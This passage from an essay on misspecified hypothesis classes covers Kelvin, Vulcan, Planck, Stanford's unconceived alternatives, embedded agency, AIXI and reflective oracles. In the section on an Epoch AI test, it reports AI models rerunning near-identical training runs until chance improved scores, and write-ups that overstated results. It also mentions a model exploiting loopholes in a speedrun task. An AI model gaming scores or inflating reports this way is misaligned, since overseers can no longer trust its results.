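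Large swings in belief are another sign that the truth is missing. An agent that is 99.9% sure of a hypothesis has, by its own probabilities, at most a one in 500 chance of ever falling back to 50%, but the agent with the hypotheses of 40% and 60% does so repeatedly. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) bases a test on a similar idea, using a more cautious rule than Bayes'. If the agent's beliefs never settle on a single hypothesis, the class must be misspecified. Beliefs can still settle when the class is misspecified, though. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an agent with the same two hypotheses will settle on 60%.

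Whether an agent detects its mistakes depends heavily on which errors it measures and which forecasts it groups together. Checking log loss alone would miss the problem that Grünwald and van Ommen found, since the mixture's log loss was good. They also measured the ratio of the agent's actual squared error to the error it expected, and a ratio above one means the agent is overconfident. The same ratio would expose the instructor's mistake. If the instructor's hypotheses put the variance of the noise at one, the expected squared error is 1, but the actual error is about 1.56. Sorting the forecasts by first performance would show where the errors come from. After a first performance of −2 and some criticism, the instructor expects −1.71 on average, but the true average is 0. An agent that checked only its average forecast after praise and after criticism would find nothing wrong.

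Checking an agent's past forecasts cannot test its beliefs about actions it never takes. The system that always agrees expects 60% approval and gets 60%, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and its log loss is what it expected. Suppose its designers make it give an honest answer one time in ten. Its estimate of θ will then settle at 0.56, and it will expect 44% approval for honesty, but 80% of users will approve. After a hundred honest answers, anyone who compared the forecasts with the results would see the mismatch. Yet the system will still prefer to agree, because its hypotheses cannot represent the possibility that users like both. Bayes' rule will change its preference only if honest answers make up more than a quarter of the total.

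An agent can also pass every check because it expects the world to be unpredictable. If its only hypothesis is a fair coin and the digits alternate between 0 and 1, half of them are 1s and the agent loses exactly one bit per digit, as it expected. A check for repeated patterns would catch this case, but no statistical test that a program could carry out would help the universal predictor with Chaitin's Omega, whose digits are random enough to pass them all. The predictor's forecasts and losses are much the same as for coin tosses, so the agent would see no sign that its class had left anything out.

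## What does the history of science show?

In 1897, the British physicist Lord Kelvin said that the Earth had been solid for between 20 and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic was sound and his measurements were good, but his hypotheses all shared a false assumption. Other scientists have made the same kind of mistake, and their cases show how confident a careful reasoner can become when every hypothesis they consider is false.

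### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Kelvin imagined that the Earth began as molten rock, solidified at one high temperature throughout, and then lost heat only by conduction. The cool outer layer thickens with time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth in an older planet. The age is

t = T² / (πκG²)

where T is the starting temperature, measured from that of the surface, G is the rate at which temperature now rises with depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, written in 1862, Kelvin put T at about 3,900 °C and G at about 36 °C per kilometre, which gave 98 million years. He knew little about the properties of very hot rock, so he allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million.

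His hypotheses therefore covered many values of the three numbers. But as the geologists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter explain in American Scientist (2007), he also assumed that the Earth was rigid, that its properties were the same throughout, and that it had no undiscovered source of energy. He had considered one such source, slow chemical burning deep underground, but thought it extremely improbable.

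He also calculated separately that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. The agreement between the two estimates must have reassured him, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both assumed there was no unknown source of energy.

Better data then led Kelvin further from the truth. Experiments showed that a typical basalt melts at about 1,200 °C, and since the calculated age depends on the square of the melting temperature, this alone cut the estimate to about 10 million years. In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, Kelvin allowed for the effect of pressure on melting and came close to another scientist's figure of 24 million years. His upper limit was 11 times too low in 1862 and more than 110 times too low in 1897. More data had narrowed the range around the best age his model allowed, which is the process Berk's theorem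 describes in general terms.

In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, questioned Kelvin's assumptions rather than his arithmetic. If heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior can keep supplying the outer layer with heat, and the steep rise in temperature with depth will last much longer. Perry calculated that if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covered a fluid that convection kept well mixed, the measured temperatures would fit any age up to two or three billion years.

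Kelvin knew from the tides that the outer part of the Earth was as rigid as steel, and he thought this ruled out a fluid interior. Perry replied that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. He gave the example of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin liked to use to illustrate the ether, the medium then supposed to carry light. Kelvin showed audiences that, over a year, corks would rise through a layer of the wax and bullets would sink. Kelvin already had the idea he needed but did not apply it to the Earth. His published reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, treated Perry's case as depending mainly on a different suggestion, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, and cited new measurements against that suggestion.

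The American Scientist article shows that accounting for radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, although people often blame his error on not knowing about it. In his model, only the outermost 100 kilometres could lose much heat in 100 million years, so radioactive heat from the other 95% of the mantle would never have reached the surface. Even with today's best values for the three numbers he used, his method gives between 24 and 96 million years.

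Kelvin did allow for some unknown causes. In the 1860s he said that the Sun could not keep us warm for many million years more unless there were new sources of heat "prepared in the great storehouse of creation". This reservation was sensible, since the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but it did not correct his estimate of the Earth's age, which was wrong mainly because he assumed the Earth was rigid.

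In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued that Kelvin was far too sure of himself. He listed phrases such as "certain truth" and "no other possible alternative", and complained that Kelvin had not considered the alternatives. He suggested that the Earth might have grown slowly from meteorites without ever melting, and that atoms might contain enormous unknown energies. He was right about the atoms, and he could see that Kelvin's confidence was unjustified even though he did not know which assumption was false.

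### The planet Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had good reason to trust his hypotheses. In 1846 he used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he predicted.

Mercury's orbit also had an irregularity. The orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. In modern figures, it moves by 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. Le Verrier estimated the unexplained part at 38 in 1859, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb later raised the estimate to 43.

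Le Verrier's hypotheses allowed any arrangement of bodies that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. A heavier Venus could have explained Mercury's motion but would also have disturbed the Earth's. He concluded that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor reported a black dot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier questioned him and was convinced. The planet became known as Vulcan. Other astronomers searched for it for decades without a confirmed sighting. Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877.

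Some astronomers tried changing the law instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would behave correctly if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, but this turned out not to fit the motion of the Moon. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the extra movement per orbit, in radians, as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is here the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.1036 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so the total is 43, and Einstein had no spare number to adjust.

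A wider hypothesis class might not have helped Le Verrier much. An agent with relativity among its hypotheses might still have believed in something like Vulcan for quite a while. Einstein quoted an observed value of 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, for Mercury's extra motion. If we treat the 5 as a standard error, the evidence against zero extra motion is worth about 58 bits. But a hidden planet with a suitable mass and orbit fits the observation equally well, and specifying these might take only 20 or 30 bits. On this evidence alone, relativity would have been more probable than Vulcan under the universal prior only if its description was at most 20 or 30 bits longer than Newton's, which seems unlikely. The failed searches counted against a planet, but astronomers could propose a cloud of dust instead, as Hugo von Seeliger did in 1906.

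### Euclidean space and continuous energy

Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that we know the truths of geometry before any experience, because space is the form in which our minds arrange what we perceive. He meant Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of every triangle add up to 180°. If Kant was right about physical space, no measurement could count against Euclid, which amounts to giving Euclidean space a probability of one.

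Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately worked out a geometry in which the angles of a triangle always add up to less than 180°, and in 1854 Bernhard Riemann described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place. The difference from 180° is tiny in small triangles. On the Earth's surface, for example, the angles of a triangle covering one square kilometre add up to only 0.005 arcseconds more than 180°.

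General relativity, which uses Riemann's geometry, predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, about half of which comes from the curvature of space. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919, and the photographs they trusted most showed deflections of about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds.

Someone determined to keep Euclid could still do so. As the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed, we can always suppose that some force bends light and distorts rulers in just the right way. An agent that was certain of Euclid would have to reason like this, and might forecast the starlight correctly with a more awkward theory. (Some of Kant's defenders say that he was describing human perception and not the space of physics, in which case the measurements do not refute him.)

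Physicists in the 1890s were sure that a vibrating object could have any amount of energy. Few would have listed this as a hypothesis, because it was built into their mathematics. Combined with the standard theory of heat, this assumption implies that every vibration has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no limit to how fast vibrations can be, a warm oven would then contain infinite energy. Physicists fully recognised this difficulty only after 1900.

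In December 1900 Max Planck derived a formula that fitted new measurements of the light inside hot ovens. He supposed that a vibration of frequency ν could have energies only in whole multiples of hν, where h is a very small constant. The average energy then becomes

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

The average energy of a slow vibration is almost exactly kT. It falls to about 0.0005 kT when the vibration is so fast that hν is ten times kT, so the fast vibrations hold very little energy and the total is finite.

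In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann divided energy into units to make arrangements of molecules easier to count, then let the size of the units shrink to zero. Planck's formula works only if the units do not shrink to zero. Historians disagree about whether Planck believed in 1900 that energy really comes in units. He later called the assumption an act of desperation and spent years trying to reconcile it with the older physics.

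### Lengths that no fraction describes

In the 5th century BC, Greek mathematicians found that their means of description was too limited. Aristotle reports that the followers of Pythagoras thought all things were numbers, by which they meant whole numbers. If so, any two lengths should be in a ratio of two whole numbers.

The ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Suppose it were p/q, in lowest terms. By Pythagoras's theorem, p² = 2q², so p is even and we can write it as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r² and q is even too. But p and q cannot both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

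No measurement could have shown that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side is not a fraction of whole numbers. The fraction 99/70 is within one part in 19,000 of the true ratio, and other fractions come as close as anyone likes. A Greek builder who believed only in fractions would have lost nothing, but mathematicians' proofs about ratios no longer covered every length.

In the following century Eudoxus repaired the theory with a new definition. The ratio of a to b equals the ratio of c to d if, for every pair of whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb in the same way (greater, equal or less) as mc compares with nd. With this definition, the Greeks could compare ratios that no pair of whole numbers expresses. They had to extend their language before they could state the right answer, whereas Kelvin's successors could correct his mistake with the mathematics he already used.

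### Unconceived alternatives

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that such failures are normal. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*).

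Stanford answered that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held, according to Votsis's review of the book. Stanford's main example is inheritance. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the same part in the child. He does not seem to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and that we should treat current theories as useful instruments rather than true descriptions.

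*Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022) reports one objection to Stanford's argument, which is that each past failure has an explanation in its own circumstances, so we can't assume that scientists today are in the same position. The paper itself proposes treating the argument as a reminder that scientists have a duty to look for alternatives. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* denies that history gives us evidence of plausible missing theories in particular fields, but holds that people who believe our best theories still need evidence that there are none. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* doubts Stanford's claim that his argument is the most important challenge to those theories.

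Other philosophers reply that scientists usually keep the parts of an old theory that made it successful. Newton's law accounts for 531 of the 574 arcseconds by which Mercury's perihelion shifts each century, and its predictions match those of general relativity almost exactly wherever gravity is weak and things move slowly. If the theories missing from a scientist's hypotheses tend to preserve earlier successes in this way, the scientist can be badly wrong about what gravity is and still make excellent forecasts.

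I think Stanford is right that we should expect to have missed something, but we can't infer how often this happens from a list of famous mistakes. Historians remember the planet Vulcan because it doesn't exist. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune, and that time the true explanation was among his hypotheses.

### Were the missing theories uncomputable?

As far as anyone knows, the theories that scientists came to accept were all computable. Programs simulate convection in the Earth's mantle, calculate Mercury's orbit from Einstein's equations, and evaluate Planck's formula to any precision. The Greek case fits too, since a short program can print the digits of √2 forever. The equations of physics may have some uncomputable solutions, like the wave that Pour-El and Richards found, but no theory needed one to be accepted over its rivals.

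History shows what people lost by considering only a narrow class of theories, but there is no known case in which the class of all programs was too small. This is only weak evidence that the class will always be large enough, because physicists look for theories they can calculate with.

### Containing a hypothesis and thinking of it

Even if the universal prior includes every theory that Kelvin and Le Verrier missed, an artificial agent that adopts it could still make their mistakes, because a real agent has to find the program for a theory before it can use it.

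There are about 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so the number to search doubles with each extra bit. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs per second since the Big Bang would have finished only those up to about 117 bits long, the equivalent of 15 characters of text, which is much too short for a theory of the solar system. The real limit would be lower, because some programs take a very long time to produce anything and others never do.

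A practical agent can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the programs, and it usually chooses them by altering ideas that have worked before. Le Verrier did roughly this when he reused the method that had found Neptune. The regret bound does not apply to such an agent, because a program it never runs contributes nothing to its forecasts, whatever weight the prior gives that program.

A hypothesis that no one has examined can still gain credence later, unlike one with a prior of zero. Physicists had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century for decades when Einstein found a theory that explained it. They could then give the new theory some credence and check it against the old data. Bayes' rule has no step for giving credence to a newly conceived theory, and philosophers have proposed ways to add one, such as reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis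 that none of the existing theories is true.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses does little for a reasoner whose main difficulty is finding the right one. Le Verrier would have gained more from a colleague who knew Riemann's geometry than from a guarantee that the right theory was among all possible programs.

### A test of AI researchers

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI systems can find a good idea that people have already had (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI asked them to invent a way of training a language model that improved on a strong existing method, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

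Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

The human method is an ordinary program, and nothing prevented either model from writing it. In that sense the right hypothesis was available to both models throughout, but neither found it or anything as good.

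But the test does not separate having an idea from making it work. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, and they still fell short of its results. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to reproduce the human method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. A scientist can also abandon a correct theory because of disappointing experiments.

The test also doesn't measure how often human researchers would succeed in the same position. Epoch AI chose a method that was already known to work, and nobody counted the research teams that had looked for one and failed. The test uses only one human invention for comparison, so the percentages could be quite different for another. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 reached the state of the art on a narrower task, training a small image classifier as fast as possible, although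 it also exploited loopholes in the rules. The Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem found a construction that mathematicians had missed for decades.

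## Why is the problem harder for an agent that is part of its world?

In the formal theory, agents are mostly separate from the worlds they learn about. A real agent is a physical part of its world, and so are the other agents it has to predict. As a result, its hypothesis class can fail to include the truth even if the laws of physics are simple and computable.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, which also contains her brain, her decisions and anyone trying to predict her. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent.

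### Why a complete model does not fit

Emmy cannot store a complete model of her world, because the model would have to include her own memory, and that part alone would fill the memory. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose her memory holds a billion bits and the rest of the world holds a single bit. The world then has twice as many possible states as her memory, so she cannot represent each of them separately.

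Despite this argument, the world could still have a short description. A few lines of code can generate an endless cellular automaton, and a program can contain its own source code. But Emmy also needs to know what her description implies. If she runs it to predict tomorrow's events, the program has to simulate Emmy running the program, which simulates her running it again, and so on without end.

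An agent's predictions can also change what it is predicting. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so even a careful mapmaker can't draw an accurate one.

### AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI is an ideal version of Alexei. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that would have produced everything it has seen and weights them by the universal prior. It then calculates the average total reward for every plan, including plans that depend on later observations, and takes the first action of the best one.

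Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, since those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. If an otherwise computable world contained a second AIXI, the first would have no hypothesis that described that world exactly, so its hypothesis class would be misspecified.

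Nobody can build AIXI, but cut-down versions have the same problem. An agent that considers every program that finishes within a second needs far more than a second to run them all, so its hypotheses include neither itself nor any copy of it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that an agent that follows Bayes' rule usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

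AIXI's forecasts still satisfy the regret bound in a world with a second AIXI, but its actions have no such guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume the true world is in its hypothesis class.

### Two players who try to predict each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other's choice by running its code, every simulation has to run another simulation inside it, so neither program ever finishes.

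At least one player must fail to predict the other, whatever method they use. Both programs are deterministic, so the first player's choice is fixed. Suppose it is heads. If the second player can predict this, it chooses tails. If the first player can predict that, it also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting with tails leads to the same contradiction. Giving both players halting oracles does not solve the problem, because a halting oracle works only for ordinary programs, and each opponent is now a program with a halting oracle.

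Game theorists let the players choose at random. If both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But this does not explain why a player would toss a coin. A player who is sure that the opponent is tossing a fair coin expects the same winnings from heads, tails or any rule for alternating between them. But if it follows a rule, the opponent may learn the rule and exploit it.

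### The grain of truth

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game forever, starting with only beliefs about one another's strategies. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and does what is best according to its beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to how the others actually play, the players will learn to predict one another and will eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

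The condition is easy to meet in some small examples. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Once either player has defected, the best reply is to keep defecting. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. The best strategy therefore also has this form, so each player's class contains the other's strategy. But Leike and colleagues point out that if we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class.

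It is hard to find a large class that works. If a single agent is observing the weather, it may be wrong to assume that the truth is in its class, but the assumption is at least consistent. Among several agents it can contradict itself, because what each agent does depends on what the others believe. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a result that John Nachbar published in 1997. In games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

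- The players learn to predict each other.
- Making a simple change to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the class.
- For every strategy that uses chance, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- The class always contains a strategy that is close to the best reply.

The conflict appears in matching pennies when the first player uses a deterministic strategy from the class. The second player could work out each of that strategy's choices and do the opposite. The second player's strategy is then a simple change to the first player's, so it is also in the class, and the first player should learn to predict it and start winning. But the second player wins every round.

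### An agent that predicts its own actions

An embedded agent's hypotheses should cover its own behaviour, since that is part of the world. This makes it harder to compare actions. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this ratio is zero divided by zero.

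Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse case, in which an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what it will get. Suppose it proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It would then take the $5, which would make the whole statement true, because logic counts an if-then claim as true when its "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the $10. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever an agent can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

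Some uncertainty about its own actions would let the agent avoid dividing by zero, but its forecasts could still be unreasonable. An agent that always turns left might expect to turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would keep turning left.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent. Their joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so its hypotheses predict both. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. When it acts, the hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, which can change what it expects to observe.

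Joint AIXI's actions still come from a process outside its hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the sequence of actions. They therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and ask what joint AIXI could learn in the worst case.

### Failing to learn to copy

In perhaps the simplest possible environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. Its history is a sequence such as 00110011, in which every digit in an even position copies the digit before it. Although a child would soon notice this pattern, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the universal predictor never becomes reliably confident of the copies on some sequences of this kind. The probability it assigns to the correct copy keeps falling below some fixed level less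 than one.

Some programs print a few digits and then nothing more, so the universal prior always leaves some probability for the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues use this to build a string that the predictor wrongly expects to end. They approximate the prior from below, and whenever the running total for one possible next digit passes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, they append the other digit. Each step rules out continuations with a total probability of more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the string must eventually stop growing, and then neither possible next digit has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Yet the string is quite probable, because a program can carry out this procedure given only the number 1,000, which takes about 20 bits to specify. The predictor is therefore almost certain that nothing will follow.

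They then join strings like this one, with lower and lower thresholds, and write every digit twice. Some of the programs that stop early now stop between a digit and its copy. Each time this happens, the predictor assigns substantial probability to the copy never appearing.

Wyeth and Hutter deduce that joint AIXI's model gives the whole series of rewards a probability that tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it treats actions as inputs. One of its hypotheses is that the reward equals the action, and the weight of that hypothesis never falls, however strange the actions are.

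### Why the total loss is still bounded

Joint AIXI's log loss on the copies alone therefore grows without limit. This does not contradict the regret bound, which applies to the total loss over all the digits.

A rival that assigns probability 1/2 to every free digit and probability 1 to every copy loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs. If its weight in the universal prior is 1/1024, the universal predictor loses at most 10 bits more, or 1,010 in total. If the universal predictor loses 50 bits on copies, it loses at most 960 on the free digits, at least 40 fewer than the rival.

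The predictor can save this much because the free digits come from a procedure it can partly imitate. Before doubling, the string built with the threshold of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has roughly 1,000 digits or more, but the predictor loses only about 20 bits on it, plus a constant. It then loses at least about 980 bits on the next digit, less a constant, because it gave a high probability to the string ending there. Lattimore and colleagues note that doubling every digit changes the prior's probability for the sequence by at most a constant factor. Doubling therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, but it moves some of the loss from the free digits to the copies.

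This could not happen with the aliens' sheet of Omega's digits, where all the free digits came before the copies, so no later savings could make up for mistakes. If fair coin tosses determine the free digits, the predictor almost surely learns to copy, because a computable measure then generates the whole sequence.

### Removing the probability of an ending

The predictor's mistake is also less serious than it sounds, because the missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, not to the wrong digit. Suppose the predictor gives the correct copy a probability of 0.3, the wrong digit 0.0001, and an ending the rest. If we know that another digit is coming, we can divide the first two numbers by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct copy to 99.97%. Solomonoff favoured this adjustment, called normalisation.

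Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor solves the problem of copying. Suppose a computable rule predicts infinitely many of a sequence's digits, makes no forecast for the others, and is never wrong. Then the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the correct digits at the forecast positions tends to one, whatever the other digits are. This happens because a program that follows the rule for a while and then breaks it must in effect encode where to stop. As the sequence gets longer, such programs' share of the total weight tends to zero.

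Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to joint AIXI. In any deterministic environment whose responses a program can compute, the normalised version learns to predict what it will observe, even if an adversary chooses its actions. They leave open whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but think it probably does not. This is a large gap because most real environments look random to some extent. The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning might take. And an agent that learns to predict the results of the actions it takes may still predict the results of other actions badly.

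The negative result is also limited, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce one of the difficult sequences. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

### How a reflective oracle works

A better solution is to include the agent in its own class of hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

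Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If the true probability is above p, the oracle must answer yes. If it is below p, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes. (If the program might never halt, the oracle can treat the missing probability as belonging to either output, as long as it does so consistently.)

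Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer should have been no. Always saying no fails too, because the program would then always output 1. Saying yes 70% of the time also fails, because the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the oracle would have to say no every time. The only consistent solution is to say yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

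The same thing happens in matching pennies. The first player asks the oracle whether the second will choose heads with a probability greater than one half, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second asks the same question about the first, and chooses heads if the answer is no. If the second player chose heads 60% of the time, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, which contradicts the 60%. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads half the time. Each player takes a best action given correct information about the other, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

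Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, which gives consistent answers to every such question about every program. They also prove that players who use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that they will play any given Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs if they have the right reflective oracle.

### Agents inside one another's hypotheses

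Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large class of worlds with a grain of truth. The class contains every world that a program with access to random numbers and the oracle can generate, including every computable world. Such a program can also compute an agent's mixture of all these worlds. It can compute an optimal policy too, because it can query the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher expected reward. Several of these agents can therefore share a world that is in each one's hypothesis class.

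Their class avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property on his list. The class contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what the t-th program does. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th program for some t, so the opposing strategy takes a different action from it in round t.

An oracle of this kind can also be limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it with answers that each eventually settle. Leike and colleagues describe such a program. It answers a growing number of questions with increasing precision. At each stage, it runs the programs concerned for a limited time and checks that its answers are consistent so far. If it cannot extend them consistently, it changes an earlier answer.

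A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, then do the opposite without randomness, which is a contradiction. Dai's black box therefore remains outside the class, so the agents still cannot represent every possible world, even though they can represent one another.

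Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, and they supply the missing proof. If the players know the game and follow Bayes' rule with a suitable prior over this class, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

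When the players do not know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough for them to learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but under each player's prior, any change would almost certainly leave it with no reward forever, so neither tries one and learns that its prior is wrong. Thompson sampling fixes this by adding enough random exploration. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses it, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply tends to one.

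*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, combines reflective oracles with agents that, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and the class of universes has a grain of truth. The agents can therefore accurately predict others that are predicting them.

The universal prior also leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000 bits for their programs, while a universe with two copies needs little more than 1,000. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice and cooperate. An agent that considers only what its action causes would still defect, because its cooperation does not make the copy cooperate. The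 paper proves that its agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

### What the shared oracle assumes

All of these results require the agents to use the same reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, so there are two safe equilibria and a suitable reflective oracle for each. Drivers who consult different oracles could each be certain of what the other will do and still crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify in general. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

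A limit-computable oracle does not remove this assumption. Real agents would have to stop approximating it at some point, and two agents that stopped at different points might get different answers. Each would then be using a device that the other's hypotheses did not describe correctly.

The agents still need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main limitation of a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, and say it is unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement. The oracle lets an agent reason consistently about a world that contains it, but a full description of that world still would not fit in Emmy's billion bits of memory. She would need hypotheses that describe only part of the world, which infra-Bayesianism tries to provide.

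## How can an agent reason about a world it cannot describe?

None of Emmy's hypotheses can fully describe her world, but she still has to form expectations and act. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. She could reserve some probability for theories nobody has thought of yet, or stop looking for a true theory and try to forecast as well as the best of many forecasters. She could also use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, as infra-Bayesianism does, or hold provisional beliefs about facts she has not yet worked out, as logical induction does.

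### Leaving room for new theories

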